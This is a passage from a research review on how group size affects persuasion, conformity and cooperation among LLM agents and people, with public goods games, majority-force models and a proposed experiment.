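Committed agents in the experiments above only repeat a choice, but in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a persuader writes posts and comments to win over the other members of a simulated social network. The researchers copied the follower links of five real Twitter networks with 18 to 42 members and gave the persuader the most-followed position. They ran 4,400 simulations with four models and 55 policy statements, such as a proposal to make voting mandatory. In half of the simulations, a second persuader argued the opposite side.

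After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured each agent's agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model assigned to seven possible answers. The table shows the percentage of agents whose agreement rose by at least 0.10 over the run. The dense network has 65% of all possible follower links, while the other four networks have 10% to 26%.

| Model | One persuader, dense network | One persuader, sparser networks | Two opposed persuaders, dense network | Two opposed persuaders, sparser networks |
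|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | 73.9 | 64.4 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 |

In a small network with one persuader, most agents can evidently shift their opinions. The researchers suggest that a lone persuader did worse in the dense network because other agents' messages drowned it out. That is plausible, since each agent sees at most ten main posts at a time. But the researchers set each agent's starting opinion by its closeness to the persuader. In the dense network, nearly every agent was close to the persuader and started out agreeing with it, which left less room for agreement to rise.

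Every simulation included a persuader, so some of the change in agreement could have come from the agents' discussion or the model's own preferences. A small follow-up with four statements tested this by reversing the persuader's position. With GPT-4.1 and a single persuader, average agreement then fell by 0.107 instead of rising by 0.049. With GPT-4o, it still rose slightly, by 0.008 instead of 0.056. The persuader's message seems to matter, but it doesn't always determine whether agreement rises or falls.

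When two persuaders competed in the study, each post that an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 toward that persuader's side. An agent saw about 50 such posts from each side, so the total shift could reach a fifth to a third of the scale. Posts relayed by another agent generally had much smaller associations, not all of which were statistically reliable. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, relayed posts from the opposing persuader had about as strong an association as direct ones.

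With only one persuader, neither direct nor relayed posts were consistently associated with changes of opinion, which is weak support for the title's idea that cascades drive persuasion. The researchers also didn't randomize exposure, so an agent that was already changing its mind may have acted in ways that brought it more posts from the side it was moving toward.

The design can't show whether one persuader loses influence as the network grows. The persuader's share of the network falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 42, but the networks also differ in density and starting opinions, and the comparison above averages across four network sizes.

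### Persuasion through a chain of agents

In a large network, a lone persuader can reach most agents only through others. *Reasoning or Rambling?* tests indirect persuasion with chains in which one agent tries to persuade a second, which then tries to persuade a third. On factual questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded a Hunyuan model 54.2% of the time directly but only 19.6% of the time through Llama 3 8B. On questions of opinion, a different chain was slightly more effective with an intermediary (65.5%) than without one (63.9%).

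The researchers then tested longer chains that always started with Llama 3 8B and ended with DeepSeek-R1:

| Steps from first persuader to target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3, with the intermediaries in another order | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | 10.9% | 23.5% | 31.7% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| Factual questions | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% |

One suggested explanation is that an intermediary can restate an opinion in a style that suits the target better, but may lose the precision that a factual argument needs. A simpler explanation is that the last speaker matters most. In the one-step chain, Llama 3 8B addresses the target itself, while in longer chains a different model does. Consistent with this, changing the order of the intermediaries lowered persuasion on opinion questions by almost ten percentage points. Testing chains made of copies of one model would separate the effect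 of chain length from that of the last speaker.

Adding a step to a chain also differs from enlarging a group, because the target still hears from one agent. Chains get longer as networks grow, but slowly. If every agent has four partners, a message can reach at most 4 agents in one step, 16 within two and 52 within three. A message needs at least four steps to reach 100 agents and at least six to reach 1,000, so a tenfold increase in size adds only about two steps.

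## What do public goods experiments show about comparing groups of different sizes?

In the experiments so far, an agent's reward for taking a position did not depend on the size of its group, but in many real groups it does. For example, a persuader might ask members to give up money, time or computing credits for a shared project, and each member's share of the benefit may shrink as the group grows. Economists study this situation with the public goods game, and their experiments show how easily a change in group size also changes the incentive to cooperate.

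### The game and its payoff

Each of N players receives an endowment, say 10 tokens, and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number r and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes x tokens ends up with

payoff = 10 − x + (r/N) × total contributions

The fraction r/N is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount a contributor gets back from each token they contribute. When the MPCR is below 1, players get back less than they put in, so a purely self-interested player contributes nothing. But if r is above 1, the group as a whole gains from every token, and everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

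Suppose a group with a multiplier of 2 grows from 4 players to 40. The table shows what happens if the multiplier stays at 2 and if it rises to keep the MPCR constant.

| Players | Multiplier | MPCR | Net cost of contributing 10 tokens | Gain to all the others | Payoff to each if everyone contributes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 195 | 200 |

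If the larger group has the same multiplier, contributing costs each player almost twice as much. If it has the same MPCR, the cost stays at 5 tokens, but the payoff from full cooperation becomes ten times as large, and the gain over the 10 tokens that players keep if nobody contributes rises from 10 tokens to 190. An experiment can't change the group's size without also changing the multiplier or the MPCR, because the multiplier is the MPCR times the number of players.

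The choice also affects how many players must contribute for a contributor to break even. A player who gives everything earns as much as they would if nobody contributed once a total of 1/MPCR players give everything. If the MPCR is held at 0.5, that takes two players, whether the group has 4 members or 40. If the multiplier is held at 2, it takes half the group, which is 2 players out of 4 but 20 out of 40.

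### Groups of 4 to 100 people

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups would usually fail to provide public goods, because each member gains so little from contributing. His argument combines the claim that people contribute less when their personal return is lower with the claim that they contribute less simply because the group is larger.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two claims by testing groups of 4 and 10 with different values of the MPCR. People contributed less in larger groups when the MPCR fell as the group grew. When the MPCR stayed the same, group size had no significant effect, and if anything the groups of 10 contributed slightly more.

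Critics objected that 10 people is still a small group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, therefore ran 87 ten-round experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. At a constant MPCR, the groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than the groups of 4 and 10, the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, this advantage appeared at an MPCR of 0.3, but group size made no significant difference at 0.75.

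The payment method may have helped the large groups. A laboratory could not easily hold or pay 100 people at once, so most of these experiments spread the rounds over several weeks and rewarded students with up to three points on their final grade. Isaac and colleagues calculated the points as

points = 3 × (actual earnings − lowest possible earnings) / (highest possible earnings − lowest possible earnings)

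This formula gave every student the same range of points, but the range of possible earnings is much wider in a large group with the same MPCR. Each token is therefore worth fewer points. If all members have the same endowment, a student who always keeps everything earns this many more points than one who always contributes everything, with the others' choices unchanged:

| Group size | 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
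|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCR of 0.30 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| MPCR of 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At an MPCR of 0.3, being selfish was worth more than a grade point in a group of 4 and almost nothing in a group of 100. At 0.75, it was worth little at any size. This matches the results, so students in large groups may have been generous partly because they gave up so little by doing so. They may also have focused more on the dollar earnings on their screens than on the conversion. Ten of the experiments paid cash instead, but only in groups of 10 and 40.

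### Two games with opposite results

In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, Barcelo and Capraro (2014) recruited people online and paid them in cash, without converting the money into points. Each person played a single round, so nobody could react to what others had done. In the public goods game, players had 10 cents each and the MPCR was 0.5. The 62 people in the 4-player condition contributed 3.92 cents on average, and the 66 people in the 40-player condition contributed 6.91 cents. The proportion who gave nothing was 48% in the 4-player condition and 21% in the 40-player condition.

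The researchers also tested a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Here a player either keeps 10 cents or gives them up to create 30 cents for the others, who share that amount equally. With N players, of whom C others cooperate, a cooperator gains

30 × C/(N − 1) − 10

and a player who keeps the money gains the same amount without the −10. In this game, 41% of people cooperated in pairs and only 26% did so in groups of 11. The difference was statistically significant, but less clearly than in the public goods game (p = 0.04 compared with p = 0.0002).

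The payoffs help explain why the two results go in opposite directions. The table shows the effects, in cents, of giving up the full 10 cents.

| Game | Players | Net cost to the giver | Gain to each other player | Gain to all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Public goods | 40 | 5 | 5 | 195 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

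In the public goods game, a contribution helps every other player by the same amount regardless of group size, so its total value grows with the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total value of cooperating is constant, so each recipient's share shrinks as the group grows. The games also differ in how group size affects the risk of cooperating. A contributor to the public good needs one other full contributor to break even, whether the group has two members or 11, while a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma needs one other cooperator in a pair but four in a group of 11.

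To explain both results, Barcelo and Capraro propose a model in which people estimate how likely full cooperation is to hold. A player judges the chance that any one other player will defect by comparing what that player could gain by defecting with what they could lose if everyone else defected too:

chance of defection = gain / (gain + loss)

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a 1/3 chance of defecting at every group size, so the chance that nobody else defects falls from 67% in a pair to (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, in a group of 11. In the public goods game, a larger group has more to lose, so each player's chance of defecting falls from 1/3 with 4 players to about 2.6% with 40. The chance that nobody else defects then rises slightly, from 30% to 36%, while the payoff from full cooperation rises tenfold.

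The model predicts the direction of both effects but not the amounts. In the public goods game, it predicts that people will contribute nothing with 4 players and 35% of their endowment with 40, but they gave 39% with 4 players and 69% with 40. It also predicts that nobody will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with 11 players.

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only when size increases the benefit of cooperation or reduces its cost. But the prisoner's dilemma doesn't isolate size either, because each recipient's gain falls from 30 cents to 3 as the group grows. Pairs may also be a special case. In an earlier experiment they cite, which used repeated games, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five cooperated about equally.

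The two games can be seen as the ends of a range. As groups get larger, cooperation tends to rise if the multiplier grows in proportion to group size, as it does when the MPCR is constant. It tends to fall if the total benefit of each gift stays constant. Barcelo and Capraro note that between these two cases there must be a rate of growth in the multiplier that keeps cooperation level. Whether larger groups appear more or less cooperative therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the multiplier for each group size.

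### LLM agents in groups of different sizes

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models on six games, including a public goods game. They varied the group size from 3 to 10 and found no credible effect. Each extra member shifted behavior by an estimated 0.001 toward the cooperative end of a scale from 0 (the best outcome for everyone) to 1 (the outcome of purely self-interested play). Going from 3 members to 10 would therefore shift it by less than 0.01.

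This doesn't show that group size has no effect on contributions. Under the prompt's rules, the group's pool is doubled and split equally, and the paper describes no adjustment for group size. If the multiplier stayed at 2, each agent's return per token contributed (the MPCR) fell from 0.67 in groups of 3 to 0.20 in groups of 10. An agent would then have lost 33% of each token it contributed in the smallest groups and 80% in the largest. People would probably contribute less as that loss grew, and a model that responded to incentives might too.

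The estimate could hide such a response because it averages over all six games, and adding players can affect them in opposite ways. In one game, players must jointly contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds to avoid a disaster. If that target stayed the same, each player needed to contribute an average of 1.7 tokens per round with two groups of 3 but only 0.5 with two groups of 10, which makes success easier. In another game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses, so each extra player adds a risk of failure.

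The agents may also have been told the wrong group size. The standard public goods game prompt that Kumar and colleagues print describes a group of 8 members among 10 players in total, but the experiment always used two groups of equal size. An agent can only respond to the MPCR that its prompt implies, so a wrong group size would change its incentive to contribute.

In some games the agents' choices determine the group size. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose in each round between two institutions, one of which allowed members to reward and punish one another. Each institution multiplied its pool by 1.6 and divided it among the agents that joined. The MPCR was therefore 0.23 if all seven joined the same institution and 0.8 if only two did. An agent that joined alone had an MPCR of 1.6 and would profit from contributing.

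The study's main finding is that models trained to reason at length before answering often contribute less than other models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The o1-mini agents gave less even though each token usually returned more. Llama agents nearly always gathered in one institution, where the MPCR was 0.23. The o1-mini agents chose the institution without rewards or punishments 72% of the time, so it held about five of the seven agents and had an MPCR of about 0.32. The absence of punishment there may partly explain their lower contributions.

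### Discussion before contributing

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) kept the MPCR constant. In their main experiment, 12 agents formed groups of four, received 10 tokens in each of 20 rounds and played with an MPCR of 0.4. In some conditions, the agents first discussed what the group should do and why. Each agent read what the others had said so far, so they could try to persuade one another.

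The researchers then tested groups of 3, 4, 6 and 8 with small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Keeping the MPCR at 0.4 requires raising the multiplier from 1.2 in groups of 3 to 3.2 in groups of 8. The paper reports how group size changed the effect of each condition, but not how much agents contributed at each group size, so it can't show whether larger groups were more generous. It does vary discussion and group size together.

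The effect of adding discussion did not change detectably with group size. Compared with groups of 4, it was 0.25 tokens lower in groups of 3, 0.32 higher in groups of 6 and 0.07 higher in groups of 8. The margins of error were 0.7 to 0.8 tokens, so a noticeable change in either direction could have gone undetected.

The test also used a setting in which discussion rarely raised contributions. In every condition of that comparison, the researchers asked agents after each round what contribution they considered typical and what contribution they considered appropriate, then showed them their answers before the next decision. These questions alone raised contributions in all the models. In the main experiment, adding discussion to the questions and a system for choosing partners did not raise contributions in any model, and it lowered them by 0.9 tokens in Qwen. Without the questions, discussion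 raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in GPT-4o mini and 1.1 in Llama, and changed them little in the other two models. If the researchers had tested group size without the questions, they would have had a larger effect of discussion to measure, at least in Llama.

Discussion may have added so little because the agents mostly used it to confirm what they were already doing. In the first seven rounds, 15% of messages recommended a higher contribution and 74% recommended keeping the existing level. In the last six rounds, these figures were 4% and 95%.

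Muralidharan and colleagues found that the questions about typical and appropriate contributions raised contributions by 0.62 tokens less in groups of eight than in groups of four. This was the only significant result among nine comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The benefit of the questions did not change significantly across MPCR values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. This result, too, concerns the effect of the questions and doesn't show how the agents' contributions changed with the MPCR.

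### Influence by example

Agents can also influence one another through their contributions. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put zero, one or two programmed players into groups of ten. These players always contributed everything, and the other players were agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The MPCR was 0.3 in every group, so the programmed players set an example without changing what an agent got back from each token contributed.

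Without a programmed player, the estimated share of their wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round. With one, it stayed almost level, and with two, it rose by about 1 percentage point per round. After ten rounds, the agents played a single round with nine strangers and no programmed players. The number of programmed players they had met earlier made no significant difference to what they contributed in that round.

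Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied strategically without adopting a cooperative norm. The final round supports the claim that the influence did not last. Their other evidence is weaker. Agents in groups with programmed players contributed less relative to what they expected from the others, which Hu and colleagues interpret as free-riding, but "the others" include the programmed players. If two programmed players give everything and the eight agents each give 50%, an agent's nine fellow players give 61% on average. An agent that predicts this correctly and gives as much as every other agent still appears to be free-riding by 11 points.

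The group always had ten members, so the study doesn't show how many programmed players a larger group would need. Extending it to larger groups would also require choosing how to set the incentive. If the group grew to 100 and the multiplier stayed at 3, the MPCR would fall to 0.03. Ten or twenty programmed players might then fail to sustain contributions that one or two could sustain in a group of ten, even if agents were just as willing to follow an example.

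### When a plea works less well in a larger group

Suppose an agent asks the others to contribute and succeeds less often in a group of 40 than in a group of 4. If both groups have a multiplier of 2, contributing 10 tokens has a net cost of 9.5 tokens in the larger group and 5 in the smaller one. The targets in the larger group may be just as open to persuasion but have a better reason to refuse.

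Measuring contributions without a plea at each group size helps, but subtracting this baseline may not be enough. In the following invented example, the plea adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of contributing in every group:

| Group | Contribute without a plea | Contribute after the plea | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 40 players, same multiplier | 10% | 23% | 13 points |
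| 40 players, same MPCR | 70% | 86% | 16 points |

Susceptibility is lower in both large groups when measured in percentage points, although the plea has the same effect on the log-odds of contributing. In the large group with the same multiplier, most agents are very unlikely to contribute because the return is low. Many agents in the group with the same MPCR already contribute, as in Barcelo and Capraro's larger groups, so fewer are left to persuade.

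The incentive can also change what a persuader can argue. With a constant MPCR, a persuader can truthfully promise each member of a group of 40 a payoff of 200 tokens if everyone contributes, compared with 20 in a group of 4. If the plea works better in the larger group, that may be because the argument is stronger, not because the members are easier to persuade.

Games with a target have a similar problem. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* by Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), AI assistants tried to persuade people in groups of five to contribute more or less toward preventing a fictional flood. The assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions for the first few rounds, while those that encouraged selfishness had a larger and more lasting effect. Each group had to raise 6 tokens per player in each round, and the researchers lowered this target when someone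 dropped out.

This rule keeps each player's fair share constant, but each player matters less to the result as the group grows. One player's 10 tokens are a third of the 30 that a group of 5 needs, but only a thirtieth of the 300 that a group of 50 would need. An assistant could tell someone in the group of 5 that their contribution may well decide whether the flood happens, but the same claim would usually be false in the group of 50.

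## Which normalization shows whether group size matters?

Incentives are only one of the things that can change as a group grows. The number of opponents, their share of the group, the amount of text an agent reads and the number of turns it takes can change too. The main experiments on AI agents held different ones fixed:

| Study | Opposing peers | Their share | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
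| Bellina and colleagues | Rise to 10 | Stays at 100% | Rises with the opponents | Does another unanimous opponent add pressure? |
| Weng and colleagues | 3 to 6 | 50% to 100% | 6 peers | Does turning an ally into an opponent add pressure? |
| *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* | 2 to 8 | 20%, by private opinion | 10 to 40 agents | Does enlarging a mixed group in proportion change what its members say in public? |
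| De Marzo and colleagues | Whole range | Whole range | 10 to 1,000 agents | Does the response to a given split change with the total? |
| Flint and colleagues | Depend on whom an agent meets | Depends on whom an agent meets | 2 to many thousands of agents | Can the group's outcome change while each agent's choice rule stays the same? |

Results that seem to conflict can therefore come from the same kind of agent. Imagine one that counts its own answer as one vote and follows the balance of votes with a constant majority force of β = 2. Three researchers test it with three of these designs:

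| Design | Smaller number of opponents | Larger number of opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Add unanimous opponents | 1 opponent: gives way 50% of the time | 10 opponents: 96% |
| Turn allies into opponents | 3 opponents, 3 allies: 36% | 6 opponents, no allies: 95% |
| Enlarge a mixed group | 8 opponents, 2 allies: 86% | 32 opponents, 8 allies: 90% |

The first two researchers would report a large effect and the third a small one. A fourth, who measured β at several group sizes, would find no change.

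*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* also includes a test with a fixed number of dissenters. After the group discussion, a single message openly opposes the policy and asks whether anyone else feels the same way. The paper counts a cascade when open opposition then rises by more than 30 percentage points. With 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, cascades occurred in two, one, two and one of 30 scenarios, respectively. The ratio of dissenting messages to agents fell by three quarters between the smallest group and the largest, but cascades were so rare even in the smallest group that the test could hardly have detected a decline in their frequency.

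*Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes a similar open debate about whether people respond to the number of others who hold an opinion or to the share who do.

### Measuring how far an agent moved

The natural starting point is the change from an agent's solitary answer, but different ways of measuring that change can give very different results. When six peers all gave a wrong answer, Llama3-70B's accuracy on the benchmark by Weng and colleagues changed by only 2.2 percentage points. Yet the model got wrong 14.7% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. It must also have corrected many of its earlier mistakes, which can't be conformity because no peer gave the correct answer. Some of the 14.7% may therefore also be ordinary instability rather than conformity.

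The next choice is between percentage points and log-odds, and between the total effect and the effect per opponent. Suppose an agent gives a certain answer 5% of the time when alone, 20% of the time when two opponents give it and 50% of the time when eight do:

| Scale | 2 opponents | 8 opponents | Larger group relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 15 points | 45 points | 3.0 |
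| Shift in log-odds | 1.56 | 2.94 | 1.9 |
| Rise in probability per opponent | 7.5 points | 5.6 points | 0.75 |
| Shift in log-odds per opponent | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The larger group has more influence in total but less per member. The total is the better measure of what an agent will do when facing the whole group. The effect per member can help someone decide whether to add another, but the average can overstate how much the next member would add. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that ten peers raised a model's use of one of its own words by 49 points, an average of 4.9 each, but the last five added less than 0.6 each.

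Log-odds can also reveal differences between sources that don't show up in the answers. When nine friends or nine other LLMs gave a wrong answer, the models tested by Bajaj and Tiganj followed the two groups at rates that differed by at most two percentage points on each type of question. But on reading comprehension, nine friends shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds by 2.31, compared with 3.70 for nine LLMs, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

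However, log-odds are often unavailable. Bajaj and Tiganj measured them in only one model because the interfaces to the other three didn't provide the probabilities. Repeated sampling can estimate them instead, but it fails when an agent always or never gives an answer. If an agent gives an answer in 0 of 100 attempts, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity, so any shift from that baseline is infinite too. Choosing questions that an agent always answers correctly on its own makes a change in its answers easy to interpret, but makes log-odds hard to estimate from samples. Bellina and colleagues used this criterion to select their images, though the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers would have given them the log-odds directly.

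They instead summarized many of their results by the area under the conformity curve, which makes tasks or labels easy to compare but hides the effect of group size. Suppose one model conforms 50% of the time against any number of opponents from one to ten. Another conforms 5% of the time against one opponent, and its rate rises by 10 percentage points with each additional opponent, reaching 95% against ten. Both average 50%, although group size has no effect on the first model beyond one opponent and a large effect on the second. Similarly, a label that raises the area could make small groups more influential, large groups more influential, or both.

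### Counting messages, words and turns

Dividing by the number of peers assumes that each peer contributes the same amount. Weng and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds of questions the model and its six peers had been through. Llama3-70B's conformity rate in the Trust condition rose from 33.9% with one earlier round to 44.4% with five. The number of peers stayed the same, so conformity per peer would rise, as if each peer had become more influential, while conformity per message would fall. Neither measure identifies the cause, because the extra rounds also gave the peers a longer record of correct answers.

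An effect per word or per token (a short piece of text that a model processes) is useful when the amount of text is the suspected cause. It can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more peers when each peer adds one line of similar length, as in the lists that De Marzo and colleagues used. It is unusable when the prompt states the group's size as a number, because extra peers add almost no text and any added influence would produce a very large effect per token.

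De Marzo and colleagues checked whether models that can take in more text follow majorities more closely. Across ten models in groups of 50, the correlation between the length of text a model can accept and its majority force was 0.49, but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence against text length as a cause of the declining majority force, because a list of 49 short lines is far below any of these models' limits, and a model may read a long list poorly even if it can accept one.

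When agents update their opinions repeatedly, the number of turns also needs a normalization, because a fixed total gives each agent in a larger group fewer turns. If a program picks agents at random for 500 updates, each agent gets ten turns on average in a group of 50 but only one in a group of 500, where about 37% of agents never get a turn. The larger group could end up further from agreement simply because many of its agents still hold their starting opinions.

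De Marzo and colleagues avoid this by measuring time in units of N updates, so each agent gets one turn per unit on average. Flint and colleagues also use a unit that grows with the population, but their round consists of N meetings between two agents, so each agent takes part in two meetings per round on average. Ten rounds in Flint and colleagues' study would therefore give each agent twice as many turns as ten units of time in De Marzo and colleagues' study.

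Even an equal number of turns per agent doesn't make groups of different sizes comparable. A group that starts evenly split needs a chance imbalance for its agents to amplify. As a share of the group, this imbalance is roughly 1/√N, so it is about a tenth as large in a group of 10,000 as in a group of 100. According to the equations of De Marzo and colleagues, a small imbalance grows at a rate of β − 1 per unit of time. With β = 2, the larger group therefore needs about 2.3 more turns per agent (the natural logarithm of 10) to reach the same imbalance, although its members follow the majority just as closely. Stopping both groups after the same number of turns per agent could make the larger one look less inclined to agree. Measuring the choice curve directly avoids this problem.

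### How much one vote weighs

For divided groups, the important choice is whether to compare them at the same share or at the same lead in votes. De Marzo and colleagues fitted their curve to shares. They don't calculate the weight of a single vote, but it follows from their formula in a few steps. The curve is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Writing the hyperbolic tangent in exponentials gives

P(m) = e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(−βm))

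The probability of the other option, 1 − P(m), has the same denominator with e^(−βm) on top. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of e^(2βm), so

log-odds = 2βm

If the first option leads by L votes, then m = L/N, and

log-odds = (2β/N) × L

Each vote of lead therefore weighs 2β/N. If one agent switches sides, the lead changes by two votes and the log-odds by 4β/N.

The following example uses invented numbers. A model has a majority force of 3 in a group of 10 and 2 in a group of 100:

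| | 10 agents, β = 3 | 100 agents, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of joining the larger side of a 60–40 split | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Probability of joining a side that leads by two votes | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Weight of each vote of lead, in log-odds | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the majority's share is the same, the agent follows it somewhat less often in the larger group. When the majority's lead in votes is the same, the agent in the larger group follows it close to half the time. The weight of a vote falls by a factor of 15, but it would fall by a factor of 10 even with a constant β, because each vote is a smaller part of a larger group. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the change in how the agent responds to shares.

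The weight per vote is therefore a poor way to compare models measured at different group sizes. Llama 3 70B had a β of 1.7 in a group of about 30, which gives each vote a weight of 0.11. GPT-4 Turbo had a β of 3.5 in a group of about 1,000, which gives each vote a weight of 0.007. By this measure Llama looks 16 times as responsive, although it follows a majority of any given share less closely than GPT-4 Turbo does.

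The same derivation works when agents favor one of the options. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* adds a bias h to the curve, and the log-odds become 2βm + 2βh. The weight of a vote is still 2β/N, and 2βh is the agent's preference when the group is evenly split, which also depends on β. With h = 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks its favored option 60% of the time if β = 2 and 65% of the time if β = 3. A researcher who tests only one split could mistake this stronger preference for a stronger response to the group, so measuring β requires at least two splits.

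A target doesn't see its own opinion, which has a small effect in the smallest groups. In a group of ten split 6–4, an agent on the larger side sees the others split 5–4, and an agent on the smaller side sees them split 6–3. The balance they see still averages m = 0.2 across the ten agents, but because the response curve is S-shaped, their average response is slightly weaker than the response to a balance of 0.2. In a group of 100, the difference is negligible.

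### What β would do if votes were evidence

If β stays constant as the group grows, only the share of peers on each side matters, so a 60–40 split has the same effect in a group of 10 as in a group of 1,000. But if peers err independently, each vote by which the majority leads should carry the same weight in a group of any size. That weight is 2β/N, so β would have to grow in proportion to N.

Peers with shared errors fall between these cases. Using the same approximation as for the effective number of sources, a correlation of ρ between their errors divides the weight of each vote by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The table shows how β should then change if it starts at 3 in a group of 10:

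| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (ρ = 0) | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Slightly correlated errors (ρ = 0.1) | 3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Strongly correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Only the share counts | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, within the range researchers have measured among language models, β should hardly change after the first ten agents. An agent that seems to ignore group size may therefore be weighing similar models' votes about right. To find out whether the agent takes correlation into account, an experimenter would have to vary how independent the peers appear and see whether β changes.

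In this approximation, β doesn't fall as the group grows if the correlation is fixed. The declines that De Marzo and colleagues measured in older models therefore need another explanation, such as the models failing to read the long list or becoming more suspicious as groups grew. The options in that study were meaningless letters, so the votes weren't evidence about anything. The models whose β fell treated the same share differently in larger groups than in smaller ones, but this wasn't an error of judgment.

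### An experiment that could separate the explanations

De Marzo and colleagues came closest to separating number from share, because they measured many splits at several group sizes. But their lists grew longer with the group, and their agents had no answer of their own to give up. A better experiment would start with questions to which the agent's solitary answer is known and then show it 4, 12 or 36 peers. Five combinations are enough to distinguish several theories:

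| Theory | 3 of 4 oppose | 9 of 12 | 27 of 36 | 7 of 12 | 19 of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of opponents counts | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Votes are independent evidence | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Votes are correlated evidence (ρ = 0.3) | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Social impact theory (exponent 0.5) | 1 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Only the share counts (constant β) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
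| β falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The figures are calculated shifts in log-odds toward the opponents' answer, relative to the shift with 3 opponents among 4 peers. They depend on the assumption that the impact in social impact theory acts on log-odds, which the theory doesn't specify. Opponents make up 75% of the peers in the first three combinations, and they lead by two votes in the first combination and the last two.

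Some of these theories are much easier to tell apart than others. Suppose the agent has no preference when alone and the first combination shifts its log-odds by 1, so that it picks the opponents' answer 73% of the time. With 9 of 12 opposed, the independent-evidence theory predicts 95% and the constant-β theory predicts 73%. About 40 answers per combination would usually be enough to detect this difference. The correlated-evidence theory predicts 79%, and distinguishing that from 73% would take about 800 answers per combination. The experimenter should spread the answers over many questions, because any one question may give unusual results.

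Adding the unanimous groups, with 4, 12 and 36 opponents, would show whether unanimity has an effect of its own. If it does, the first ally should reduce conformity by more than a curve fitted to the divided groups predicts.

To keep text length equal across group sizes, every prompt could have 36 lines, with a neutral filler sentence of the same length in place of each missing peer's line. The filler shouldn't come from named participants, because the agent might count them as undecided members of the group. Running the smallest groups both with and without filler would show whether the extra text matters. If 3 opponents among 4 peers have less influence when 32 irrelevant lines surround them, then some of the apparent effect of a larger group comes from extra text diluting the opponents' messages.

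Filler doesn't control for repetition, since 27 opponents still repeat the same answer 27 times. Two other versions of the prompt would control for it. One repeats the answer just as often without attributing it to anyone, and the other states in one sentence how many peers hold each view. If repetition causes conformity to grow, conformity should still grow in the first version but not in the second.

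Like Itkin's tally for GPT-4o, the single-sentence version would also show whether a decline in β depends on the agent having to read a long list.

The order of the peers needs to be random too. Otherwise an agent that gives extra weight to the last few lines could seem to respond to the whole group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou handled a similar problem well by showing the answer options in 100 random orders and using the same 100 orders for the model alone and for every group size. An experiment on group size could randomize the peers' positions in the same way, and then check whether the agent follows the last four peers more closely than the first four.

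The questions should include some on which the agent, when alone, gives the opponents' answer about 5%, 20% or 50% of the time. These leave room for the rate to change and allow estimates of log-odds. A few questions that the agent always gets right would show whether a group can also override a firm answer. In a control condition, the agent would answer twice without seeing any peers.

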